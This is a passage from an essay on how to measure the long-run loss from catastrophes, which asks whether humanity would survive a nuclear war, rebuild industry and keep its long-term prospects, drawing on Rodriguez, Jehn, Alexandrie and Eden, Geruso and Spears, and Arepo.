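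Arepo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same idea. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) criticised the field's habit of sorting disasters into categories, and later proposed measuring the loss from them in "units of extinction". One unit is the expected future value that extinction today would destroy, so a loss of 0.2 units is an *L* of 0.2. In practice Arepo looks only at the chance that humanity eventually spreads to other stars, and treats the quality of life there as constant, whereas *L* also counts quality of life. By Arepo's method, a collapse that lowers that chance from 50% to 40% is a loss of 0.2 units.

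A ratio lets us compare policies without knowing how much the whole future is worth. Suppose one policy lowers the probability of a nuclear war with an *L* of 0.05 by 1 percentage point, and another lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe with an *L* of 0.8 by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, the nuclear policy saves 0.05% of the future's value and the AI policy 0.08%. The AI policy is therefore 1.6 times as good for the long run, whether the future contains a billion lives or a trillion trillion.

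But the total value does not cancel when the alternative is to help people alive today. Suppose the choice is between the nuclear policy and a programme that would save 50 million people now but do nothing for the long run. Counting only its long-run benefit, the nuclear policy is better only if the whole future is worth more than 100 billion such lives. Making that choice requires an estimate of the future's total value, and the estimates differ enormously.

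Even in long-run comparisons, *L* can depend on how long the future is. The 1,000-year delay above removed 0.12% of the value of a million-year future. If humanity lasted only 10,000 years, with the same average and final values, the same delay would remove 12%. *L* would not change for extinction or for a permanent 30% reduction in quality.

Calculating *L* also requires averaging the values before dividing. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or 10, and a catastrophe would destroy all of the large future but none of the small one. The average share lost is one half, but the expected value falls from 505 to 5, so *L* is 0.99. Expected value gives most of the weight to the possibilities in which the future is very large, and people who distrust it for that reason have the same reason to distrust *L*.

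### Why not just count existential catastrophes?

Many researchers ask only whether an event would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys most of the future's value. This test is convenient, but it is a poor unit of measurement because the boundary is arbitrary. Greaves suggests that the threshold could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. A dictatorship that destroyed 80% of the future's value would count as an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not under the 90% one.

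The category also leaves out differences between risks on either side of the boundary. If the threshold is a loss of 50% of the future's value, a 10% chance of losing 40% would not count as an existential risk, but a 1% chance of extinction would. Yet the expected loss is 4% of the future's value in the first case and 1% in the second.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which trying only to prevent existential catastrophe leads to a bad decision. Governments could form a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Someone with only that goal would choose the world government, even though the expected value of the future is 95% of the best case with it and 99% without it. The article therefore separates an action's effect on the chance of existential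 catastrophe from its effect on how good the future is otherwise. Even Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if the possible futures vary continuously from bad to good.

Arepo similarly objects to dividing collapses into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. Recovery is a matter of probability, and it is hard to say how low the probability has to be before a collapse counts as unrecoverable. Arepo points out that if today's risks are high enough, humanity might already be in an "unrecoverable" state by some definitions.

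Researchers also disagree about what an existential catastrophe destroys. Bostrom and Ord have defined it as a loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) suggests a definition based on expected value instead. Greaves shows how much the two definitions can differ with the example of a world dictatorship that people have only a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because people might overthrow the regime and build that future. In terms of expected value, *L* is 0.99 if a future under the regime has no value and overthrowing it would restore everything.

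Taken literally, this kind of potential might never fall, because, as Greaves observes, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place even after extinction. One could instead define potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. But that definition excludes the cases that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a danger because humanity would not be acting well. Greaves concludes that the only sensible meaning of lost potential is lost expected value, and this seems right. On this definition, an event can be an existential catastrophe when it happens and still turn out much less badly, if the good outcome that had a 1% chance occurs.

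### What the loss is measured against

The value expected "after the event" can reflect only what the event causes, or also what it reveals. In Greaves's example, the subjects of a secretly permanent dictatorship might one day discover that it can never fall. The discovery would make them expect a much worse future, but it would not cause that future. Greaves prefers a definition that counts only what an event would cause. This matters for nuclear war, because a war would be evidence that governments are worse at handling dangerous technology than people had hoped. That is a reason to be more pessimistic about AI too, but preventing the war would not make governments any better at handling it. *L* should therefore include only the damage the war causes, not what it reveals about governments.

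The expected value "without the event" still reflects every other danger. Suppose the future is worth 100 with neither a nuclear war nor an AI catastrophe. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that destroys everything lowers the value of the future without a nuclear war to 90. A 5% chance of a nuclear war that destroys a fifth of the future lowers its value without an AI catastrophe to 99. An *L* of 0.1 then means a loss of 9 for the war and 9.9 for the AI catastrophe. The difference is small here but would be large if the risk from AI were 50%. An exact comparison has to convert both losses to the same baseline.

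Other dangers can change whether *L* is positive or negative. Suppose civilisation collapses in a nuclear war, the survivors have a 90% chance of recovery, and a rebuilt civilisation would have a 60% chance of surviving all later dangers. The chance of a good future after the war is then 54%. If today's civilisation would have an 80% chance without the war, *L* is about 0.33. If it would have only a 50% chance, perhaps because AI is very dangerous, *L* is −0.08. The war would then count as a slight improvement even if it killed billions of people, because in a long enough future their deaths are a tiny part of the total.

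## Would humanity survive and rebuild after a nuclear war?

A nuclear war could permanently end industrial civilisation if it caused a civilisational collapse and the survivors then died out or never regained industry. That depends on three probabilities:

- *c* is the chance that the war leads to a global collapse.
- *e* is the chance that a collapse leads to extinction within decades.
- *r* is the chance that survivors who avoid extinction eventually regain roughly today's technology.

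Together they give:

**Chance of permanent loss = *c* × [1 − (1 − *e*) × *r*]**

If *c* is 50%, *e* is 5% and *r* is 90%, for example, the chance of permanent loss is about 7%.

### From war to collapse

The most detailed work on extinction after a collapse is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). Rodriguez counts an event as a collapse only if nearly all of the world's critical systems, including power, water, industrial farming, telecommunications and government, fail at the same time for more than six months.

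Even a very large nuclear war might not make society collapse everywhere, because its effects would be uneven. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez said that society could collapse on one continent and continue on others. New Zealand, Tasmania and the Pacific islands are among the places most likely to escape the worst effects.

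Pessimists think modern economies depend on each other too much for this. One expert told Rodriguez that some resilience experts expect the world economy to collapse if 40% of people die or stop working, though she found no written source for the figure. She also describes an experiment in which participants ran imaginary power companies, each supplying ten cities. Some could send surplus power between cities, which let them make do with smaller reserves. Their companies were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten cities at once.

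One reader of Rodriguez's study replied that if a pandemic killed half of humanity but left the machines intact, the other half could run the best farms, oil wells and power stations. The reader argued that the world has a lot of spare capacity, since farming makes up only about 5% of the world economy and most of that effort goes into luxuries such as meat and expensive fruit. A nuclear war, unlike a pandemic, would also destroy power stations and ports, and the soot could ruin harvests in the countries that escaped the bombs.

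Hiroshima recovered quickly. The bomb destroyed or badly damaged about 90% of its buildings, yet some trains were running on the second day and a bank reopened within days, as Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris. But most of Japan was still working and could send help. After a global war, many cities would need help at once and few places could give it. Rodriguez assumes that a global collapse has happened and asks whether anyone would survive it. She gives no probability that a nuclear war would cause one.

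### From collapse to extinction

Rodriguez estimated the chance that each of three catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation. The last row shows her probabilities as listed in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, where Grilo (2022) used them as inputs to a separate estimate.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Moderate pandemic | Nuclear war with nuclear winter | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
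| Share of people killed at first | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Survivors at first | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Damage to infrastructure | None | Major | Extensive |
| Change in climate | None | Severe cooling | Severe but temporary cooling |
| Chance of extinction | Below 0.01% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 30% |

Case 2 is the closest to a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, but it is more severe than the high estimate given earlier, in which blast and famine kill about 5 billion of 8 billion people.

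In Case 1, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, survivors would have a "grace period" in which they could live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. She estimates that these supplies would last billions of people several months to a year. Fighting and hunger would then reduce the 4 billion survivors to 10–100 million, for whom the remaining supplies might last from a year to a decade or more. In that time they could learn to farm, fish and hunt, and many would already know how, since 1 to 2 billion people alive today are probably subsistence farmers.

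These figures are very rough, and Rodriguez says her sources for them were particularly poor. In the later interview she estimated a much shorter time, with grain lasting 4 billion people only a week or two. Food stocks also vary by season, and one reader calculated that the world has about half as much stored food just before the northern harvest as at the end of the year.

In Case 2, the war also cools the climate. Rodriguez cites models in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C. Ordinary farming would fail across most of the north but might continue in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. She assumes that the war would destroy 55% of stored supplies, but expects the rest to last the survivors between a year and a decade or more. The cold would last between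 one and ten years, after which normal farming would become possible again. Her best guess is that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive.

Radioactive fallout would kill more people but probably not everyone. An older study of a war with 10,000 megatons of explosive power found lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez puts today's US and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which would reduce the share to 7.5% if fallout is proportional to explosive power. Untended nuclear reactors could also melt down, but Australia, for example, has only one.

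The survivors of Case 3 would have more supplies than they could use before the food spoiled, but their small number would put them at risk. Rodriguez expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce them from 800,000 to tens of thousands over the following decades. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when an initial catastrophe leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people alive, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

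### Scattered groups

The main reason for Rodriguez's optimism is that the survivors would be spread out. A drought or an epidemic might wipe out one group, but humanity would survive if any group did. If there are *n* groups, and each has the same independent chance *x* of dying out, then:

**Chance of extinction = *x*ⁿ**

If the 800,000 survivors of Case 3 lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they all died out would be about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% chance for each group, it would be 45%. But Rodriguez thinks a group of that size would have at most a 90% chance of dying out, and at 90% the chance that all 80 died out would be about 1 in 5,000.

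This calculation is weakest in assuming that the groups' chances of survival are independent. Nuclear winter would affect every group, and so might a lingering biological weapon. If there is a 5% chance that some common cause kills all the groups, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make her calculation too optimistic. The formula gives a result close to zero for almost any plausible set of groups, so most of the 1% to 10% probability she states for Case 2 has to come from shared dangers or from mistakes in the reasoning.

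Another reader noticed a tension in the Case 1 calculation. Rodriguez thinks it implausible that a large group would have a 99% chance of dying out, but she also expects violence and hunger to reduce 4 billion people to perhaps 50 million, which gives each person almost a 99% chance of dying. The calculation should therefore start with the people left after the violence and hunger. That would not necessarily make the risk high, because the Case 3 calculation starts with only 800,000 people and still gives a fairly low risk under most assumptions.

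### How few people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals with which a species is likely to survive. Rodriguez uses a figure of 100 to 1,000 people, based mainly on genetic diversity and assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller population suffers from inbreeding but does not necessarily die out. She points out that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

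The people also have to live together or be able to reach each other. If the survivors of Case 3 were scattered in bands of ten, each band would on average have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thinks some bands would meet within a generation, because people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and could signal with fires or simple radios. Fear of disease might keep them apart for years, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation.

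Critics with a background in biology think that 100 to 1,000 is too low because a small population can die out from bad weather, an epidemic or a few years with too few births, as well as from genetic problems. Conservation biologists account for these dangers when they study other species, and their estimates of a minimum viable population are often in the thousands. Humans can store food, make clothes and plan ahead, so those estimates may not apply to them. But if the true minimum for humans is 5,000, none of the 800 groups in the example above would be safe unless it joined others.

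This criticism matters a great deal for Case 3 but much less for nuclear war, because even Rodriguez's lowest guess for Case 2 is that hundreds of thousands of people would survive, many of them in the same few habitable regions.

### How much weight can the study bear?

Rodriguez calls the study a first step. She reports spending five to eight hours in total on the questions specific to Case 2, using academic papers, reports and interviews with experts. Her probabilities are informed guesses, which some readers thought were too high and others too low.

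Several readers thought the risk in Case 2 was even lower. One pointed out that 800 million people is about the world's population in 1750, and that yields of some major crops have risen more than sixfold since then. The reader did not think nuclear winter could offset enough of that gain to leave even a 1% risk of extinction. Another thought most of the extinction risk from war comes from far larger future arsenals, such as millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of drones built to hunt people down.

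Others thought Rodriguez was too confident about how people would behave. She expects violence to fade once there is enough food for the survivors, but people also fight out of revenge, ambition or fear that others will attack first. Survivors might get nuclear or biological weapons working again before they restored law or diplomacy. A partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one in this respect, since more people would still be able to use such weapons.

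Rodriguez also did not estimate the risk of a second catastrophe while humanity is weak, the chance that people survive for thousands of years without industry and then die out, or the chance that they rebuild under a permanent dictatorship. A low value for *e* therefore does not mean that a collapse would do little harm to the long-run future. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, a 2019 paper by Baum and colleagues, treats extinction soon after a catastrophe as only one of several possible outcomes for survivors.

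### Why the survivors might regain industry

People rebuilding after a war would know that electricity, vaccines and engines are possible, which nobody knew the first time. They would also have books, and broken machines to take apart.

Rodriguez argues that the most useful knowledge is usually the most widespread. Few people can perform brain surgery, but many know that germs cause disease, and that knowledge saves far more lives. Even if 99% of people died, many trained chemists would probably survive. No one person knows how to run a power grid, but many people know parts of the job, and there are manuals for the rest.

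Survivors could also reuse the huge amounts of steel, copper and aluminium in the ruins of modern cities. This would spare them much of the mining and smelting, which were among the hardest tasks for early societies. In the 1990s, people in besieged parts of Bosnia made electricity with car parts turned by river currents. If some regions kept their factories and universities, they could help the others. China, for example, cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, largely by using technology that other countries had already developed.

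The population could recover quickly too. At 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, a population that had lost 90% of its people would return to its old size in about a century. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that it would take about 240 years at the rate of earlier farming societies. That seems too fast, because it requires growth of almost 1% a year, far above the world's rate for most of history. Survivors with plenty of empty farmland and some knowledge of medicine might still manage it.

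### Why they might not

Skills can disappear even when people need them. Rodriguez gives the example of a Polynesian island community that lost the ability to build boats and was stranded. In a small population, few people learn each skill, and most do it less well than their teacher. A larger population is more likely to produce someone who improves on the teacher.

Books would help, but instructions are hard to follow without practice. Members of several European expeditions starved in places where local people lived well, because they did not know how to find or prepare the food. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found almost all the information the explorers had lacked, but using it while hungry, cold and frightened would be much harder than looking it up at home.

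Living off the ruins might also delay the return of industry. One of Rodriguez's readers argued that scavenging teaches few of the skills needed for manufacturing and rewards whoever controls the best sites by force. After the Soviet Union broke up, some owners made more money selling factories for scrap than running them.

The most serious doubt about rebuilding is whether survivors could get enough fuel. Britain's Industrial Revolution relied on coal that people could dig up with simple tools. Much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach is now gone, and survivors would lack the machines needed to get at the rest. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation called *The Knowledge*, concluded in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) that rebuilding without them would be difficult.

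Old solar panels would not help for long. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* summarises Dartnell's argument that their output falls by about 1% a year, so a panel would produce little more than a third of its original power after a century. Dartnell also says that making new ones takes processes much like those used for computer chips. Dartnell thinks charcoal is more promising. Brazil makes it on a large scale from fast-growing trees, so an industrial society can get some of its fuel and raw materials from wood. But growing trees takes up land that people might need for food, and few regions have as much suitable land as Brazil. In a version of the essay on Gizmodo, Dartnell points out that survivors would also have to replace crude oil as a raw material for pesticides, plastics and other bulk chemicals.

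Expensive energy could prevent recovery instead of only delaying it. A society escapes subsistence farming when its output grows faster than its population for a long time. If expensive energy keeps output from growing fast enough, the extra food may only support more people at the same low standard of living.

An unstable climate could have the same effect. Farming appeared in several parts of the world soon after the last ice age ended and the climate settled. The cold of a nuclear winter would pass within about a decade, but greenhouse warming would remain. Rodriguez has since become more worried about lasting stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

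### What history shows about recovery

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on collapse, estimated how long recovery would take from the lowest starting point. Jehn (2024) assumed that survivors had gone back to hunting and gathering, and added up how long each later stage typically took:

| Stage | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | About 2,000 years | Archaeology of early farming and of past population declines |
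| Early farming to a complex society without industry | About 2,500 years | Historical records from 23 regions |
| Complex society to modern industry | About 500 years | Share of workers in farming since 1300 |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range from 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate for the middle stage has the best support, and the others are more indirect. It comes from Wand and Hoyer (2024), who used a large historical database to track how societies became more complex. For the earliest stage, Jehn relied partly on a study by Riris and colleagues (2024), which used radiocarbon dates to track populations over the past 30,000 years. Most of the declines they found lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000. However, the study measured how long populations took to return to their old size, which is a different process from inventing farming.

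Rodriguez's best guess is much shorter, at most a couple of thousand years. Much of the difference arises because Jehn's figures describe people who had to invent everything themselves, while Rodriguez expects survivors to copy what they find. One of Jehn's examples supports her, because Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did but nobody had thought of it.

Whether humanity recovers may matter more than how long recovery takes. Humans survived at least 100,000 years of natural dangers without modern technology. If the natural risk of extinction is 1 in 100,000 a year, the risk over a 5,000-year recovery is about 5%, and if it is 1 in a million a year, about 0.5%.

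The likelihood of each stage is harder to estimate. The philosopher Karim Jebari (2019), in *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, compares the question to a debate in evolutionary biology about how far the forms of life depend on chance. Farming began independently in several places, so it probably doesn't depend on rare luck. Industry began only once, in Britain, but British methods spread so quickly that other countries had little time to invent their own, so the single origin is weaker evidence of luck than it seems. Jehn thinks survivors would probably return to a complex farming society within a few thousand years, but is quite uncertain whether they would go further.

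Past collapses are an imperfect guide to a global one. Archaeologists often use Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse, which Roman's *Theories and Models* gives as a rapid and significant loss of a society's political and social complexity. By that definition, a society can collapse while most of its people go on farming much as before. *The people's history of collapse*, discussing Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*, also notes that the written records come mostly from rulers and the educated, who had the most to lose. Collapse may have been less terrible for other people than those records suggest.

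People have recovered from enormous losses before. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and the survivors kept producing enough food. But earlier collapses were regional, so neighbouring societies kept their skills and could trade or send settlers, and most people then already knew how to grow food. Riris and colleagues also found that societies with more frequent declines tended to recover faster from later ones, which is discouraging for a global economy that has never collapsed. The historical record is subject to a selection effect too, since no one would be left to study a human extinction.

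### How likely is recovery?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery from a collapse at 95% or more with today's resources, but below 90% once people have used up the fossil fuels that are easy to reach. By those figures, using up those fuels would more than double the chance of never recovering, from 5% or less to more than 10%.

We can use MacAskill's figures to approximate *r* and Rodriguez's range for Case 2 as *e*. The chance that a collapse is permanent is then 6% to 15% if *r* is 95%, and 11% to 19% if *r* is 90%. These results may be slightly too high, because MacAskill's figures may already allow for some risk of extinction. Multiplying them by *c*, the chance that a nuclear war causes a global collapse, gives the chance that the war causes a permanent collapse.

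Ord's estimates imply that about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would destroy humanity's long-term potential, which is consistent with the lower end of this range. The risk would be that high if one such war in three caused a global collapse and 6% of those collapses were permanent. If every such war caused a collapse and 19% of collapses were permanent, the risk would be almost ten times as high. Most of that difference comes from *c* and *r*, which researchers have studied less closely than the chance of extinction.

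Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, also thinks extinction and permanent collapse are both unlikely but nobody can rule them out. Belfield thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the rebuilt world.

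## Would a rebuilt civilisation have the same prospects as ours?

Survivors of a nuclear war could regain industry and still have a worse future than the world would have had without the war. Their population might stay permanently smaller, so fewer people would ever live. They would also regain the power to destroy themselves, and they might use it. Either possibility would raise *L*, the share of future value lost.

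### Lives lost now and lives lost later

Alexandrie and Eden study whether the population would stay smaller, in a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They compare what a catastrophe does to people alive today with what it does to everyone who would ever live:

**Long-term value ratio = percentage of all current and future lives lost ÷ percentage of current lives lost**

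Extinction kills everyone and destroys all future value, so the ratio of the share of future value lost to the share of people killed is 1. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity and leaves every later generation half as large also has a ratio of 1. If the population recovers, the ratio is below 1. Suppose a war kills 60% of people, and the population stays 60% lower for 500 years of a million-year future. The war then removes about 0.03% of all lives in that future, and the ratio is 0.0005. If the population instead falls further and further below what it would have been without the war, the ratio is above 1.

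In an online summary of the chapter, Alexandrie writes that recovery makes the ratio higher than 1. This must be a slip, since the ratio is below 1 according to both its definition and the chapter's derivation.

If quality of life stays the same, *L* equals the ratio multiplied by the share of people killed. Alexandrie and Eden use the ratio instead because they want to know where a donor's money does the most good. They assume that policymakers care only about people alive today and already divide their budget perfectly by that standard. An extra dollar then saves the same expected number of current lives whichever catastrophe it helps to prevent.

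Suppose an extra million dollars would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The same money spent on preventing a war that would kill half of humanity must then lower the risk of that war by two in a billion, or policymakers would already have moved money from one to the other. If the war would also halve the number of future lives, both uses of the money are equally good for the long run, because extinction would be twice as bad but the money reduces the risk of war by twice as much.

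That assumption is hard to believe. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even for the sake of people alive today, and nothing suggests that they divide the money well. One reader of the chapter also pointed out that spending rarely reduces the risk of only one size of catastrophe. Preparing for pandemics, for example, lowers the chance of both mild ones and the worst. This overlap makes the differences between interventions smaller but doesn't show which is better. But the chapter's population models don't depend on how governments spend, so they can still help estimate *L*.

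### Would the population grow back?

If half of all people suddenly disappeared and everything else survived, each remaining farmer would have twice as much land and each factory worker twice as many machines. Wages and average wealth would probably rise. Something like this seems to have happened after the Black Death, although historians disagree about how much workers gained. Whether the population then recovered would depend on how these new circumstances affected the number of children people had.

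In the social determinants model, families aim for the number of children that their culture considers ideal, so a population that loses half its people stays half as large as it would have been, at least until the culture changes.

In the **Barro-Becker model**, which economists commonly use for modern birth rates, richer parents can afford more children, but higher wages also mean they lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. Alexandrie and Eden ran the model with standard values, generations of 25 years and no technological progress. After a loss of less than about 13% of people, the population partly recovered, but after a larger loss it shrank further. The eventual loss was greatest relative to the initial one, at nearly 2.4 times, when the initial loss was about 35%, leaving the population more than 80% smaller. They warn readers to conclude only that such cases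 are possible.

In the Malthusian model, a disaster leaves more land for each survivor. People grow richer and have more children, so the population rises until it reaches the old limit set by natural resources.

Alexandrie and Eden consider a nuclear war that kills 50% of the population and destroys 50% of the capital, meaning the buildings, machines and other equipment used to produce things. Each survivor would have as much capital as before, so wages would stay the same and, in the Barro-Becker model, so would the number of children per family. The population would stay 50% smaller for ever, giving an *L* of 0.5.

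| Model | Ratio if only people are lost | Ratio if people and capital are lost equally |
|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | 1 | 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Below 1 for losses under about 13%, above 1 for larger ones | 1 |
| Malthusian | Below 1 | Below 1 if natural resources survive, 1 if they shrink equally |

A real nuclear war might not destroy people and capital in equal proportion. Famine could kill far more people than the explosions, and it leaves machines intact. The war could therefore be closer to a disaster that kills only people, which is the case where the models' predictions differ most.

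The models also describe working economies, so they are a reasonable guide to a war that leaves markets and industry running on a smaller scale, but a poor guide to civilisational collapse. After a collapse, most survivors would probably depend on the land for food, and the Malthusian model fits such societies best. Their population would grow until the land could support no more people with the methods they had. It could not return to 8 billion until they regained modern farming technology.

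Most economists think the Malthusian model no longer explains birth rates, because families have become smaller as people have become richer. Alexandrie and Eden suggest it could apply again if groups that have many children gradually make up more of the population, or if AI lets machine labour multiply until it runs short of energy or land. They add that such futures contain the most people, so they could account for most of the expected value even if they are unlikely.

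This last point, which they leave to a footnote, may be the best reply to their argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a huge future, worth 1,000, in which the population would recover completely from a war. Otherwise the future is worth 1, and a war would halve that value. The war lowers the expected value from 100.9 to 100.45, so *L* is only about 0.004, even though the population fails to recover in nine cases out of ten. Anyone who cares about the far future because it might be enormous should therefore focus on how a war would affect the enormous futures.

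Alexandrie and Eden use a calculation to show how much depends on permanence. Bed nets save a life from malaria for about $5,000. The world has about $40,000 of capital per person, so saving a life and providing the capital to go with it costs about $45,000. If the population stays larger by the same proportion for ever, and the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion lives. That is over 1,000 times as many as an earlier estimate for $100 spent on preventing engineered pandemics. They don't take the figure literally, and nobody should, because it relies on one model of family size staying true for as long as humanity exists.

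### A world that is already shrinking

The population may be about to fall even without a war. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, calculated what would happen if every country's birth rate settled near the recent American level of 1.66 children per woman, below the roughly 2.05 a population needs to replace itself. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to below 10 million by 2445, or by 2280 if every country instead had the East Asian rate of 1.2.

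Geruso and Spears do not predict that birth rates will stay low for ever, but they find little sign of a rebound. In 27 countries with good records, the average number of children per woman has fallen below 1.9 for a generation born in 1950 or later, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them.

At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 81% as large as the one before. A war that killed 60% of people would shrink the population as much as more than four generations of this decline. If the birth rate then stayed at 1.66, the population would keep falling. Recovery within about a century, which Rodriguez thought possible, would require much larger families than people in rich countries now have.

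A smaller population could also be less able to make progress and protect itself. Geruso and Spears give three reasons:

- **Specialisation:** A small economy cannot support as many kinds of expert, such as the molecular biologists who develop new vaccines.
- **New ideas:** Everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it, so a world with fewer people gets fewer ideas to share.
- **Fixed costs:** Deflecting an asteroid costs the same however many people are in danger. If people are equally rich in both cases, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million.

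In the 2025 overview *Depopulation and Longtermism*, Geruso adds that a few centuries of low birth rates would be enough to create these dangers, even if the population stabilised later.

Critics doubt that birth rates will stay low for so long. In the online discussion *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper*, several people objected that the projection extends a recent trend over a period many times longer than the trend has lasted. They also expected people who strongly want children to become more common over the generations. A colleague of Geruso and Spears replied that differences between families currently raise the birth rate by only about 4% per generation in places where it is low, and that births could reach very low levels within about ten generations. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that Spears and Geruso's later book dismisses the possibility that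 future generations will want different things.

Other participants thought AI could keep technology advancing with fewer human researchers, or that conscious AI systems might count as part of the population. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 30 billion, but they apply less to a world after a nuclear war, because survivors who had lost their chip factories and data centres could not rely on AI to make up for the missing people.

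A collapse might even raise birth rates. Geruso and Spears discuss a theory that people in rich societies have fewer children because children cost money, while in poorer societies children help to support their parents. If that is right, survivors living off small farms might have large families again, at least until they grew rich. Low birth rates would therefore be a bigger obstacle to recovery after a war that left modern life mostly intact than after a complete collapse.

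### A second time of perils

Arepo, who proposed measuring losses in units of extinction, asks whether a rebuilt civilisation would destroy itself later. In Arepo's model, a time of perils begins when a civilisation can cause its own collapse, as ours could from 1945. It ends when people have spread so far into space that no single disaster could reach them all. The civilisation has to survive every year in between:

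**Chance of success = (1 − yearly risk)^(years × friction)**

Friction measures how much longer a civilisation takes to get from its first nuclear weapons to safety because earlier civilisations have used up the best resources. Our own civilisation has a friction of 1, and a successor with a friction of 4 needs four times as many years as we do.

In Arepo's most optimistic case, the yearly risk is 0.1% and the time of perils lasts 120 years. Eighty of those years have passed, so we have 40 left. Our chance of success is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%. A successor civilisation would have to live through all 120 years, which a friction of 16 lengthens to 1,920, so its chance would be 15%. Arepo concludes that the collapse would be about 0.84 times as bad as extinction, since (96 − 15) ÷ 96 is 0.84.

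But if friction is 1, the successor's chance is 89%, and *L* is only about 0.08. All of this loss comes from having to repeat the 80 dangerous years that we have already survived. The next table gives *L* for several levels of friction and for the three yearly risks that Arepo considers. (It uses unrounded chances, which turn 0.84 into 0.85.)

| Yearly risk | Friction 1 | Friction 4 | Friction 16 |
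|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 0.3% | 0.21 | 0.73 | Above 0.99 |
| 1.6% | 0.72 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

At a risk of 1.6% a year, a collapse destroys most of the future's value even if rebuilding is no harder than building was the first time. The 1.6% comes from Arepo's guesses about how close the world came to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and a later Soviet false alarm. It is about four times Rodriguez's estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, though it also covers other dangers. The estimate of 40 remaining years has an even weaker basis. Arepo doubled Elon Musk's estimate of how long it will take to build a colony on Mars, and jokingly calls this method highly scientific.

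Nobody has measured friction. Arepo chose illustrative values of 4 and 16, loosely guided by how much usable energy different fuels provide per unit of energy used to obtain them. The argument is that each civilisation burns the easiest coal and oil, uses up uranium, and scatters phosphorus and copper so widely that collecting them again takes a lot of work.

Survivors could reuse scrap metal, but Arepo expects this advantage to fade. Much of the metal we have refined might corrode within about 500 years. If each round of recycling also loses 5% of the metal, about half would be gone after 13 rounds. A civilisation that recovers within a century or two would therefore find rebuilding easier than one that takes thousands of years.

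One commenter objected that scarce resources mainly make it harder to regain modern technology. Once a civilisation has solar panels, reactors and machines for deep mining, it has overcome the worst of the shortage, and its later progress might take no longer than ours. Arepo accepted that the essay's illustration supported this point better than the one it was meant to support. This is a strong objection to a friction of 16, which requires a civilisation with nuclear weapons to stay in its time of perils for nearly two thousand years. Friction could even be below 1 if survivors kept designs and scientific knowledge that took us decades to develop.

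The model also keeps the yearly risk constant. A poorer civilisation might take longer to build dangerous weapons as well as spacecraft, and people who remembered a nuclear war might be more careful. But old warheads might still work while new governments were weak. In a comment on Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), another reader argued that extinction risk should fall as the population grows, because killing everyone becomes harder. By the same reasoning, the risk would be higher for a small population of survivors.

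A third reader thought the problem negligible. This reader estimated that a catastrophe without advanced AI has only a tiny chance of ending humanity or preventing recovery, so the chance of two such disasters in a row is far smaller. Arepo replied that a war could do great harm without coming close to killing everyone, by forcing later generations to spend much longer in danger. This is right, but the size of the harm depends on friction and the yearly risk.

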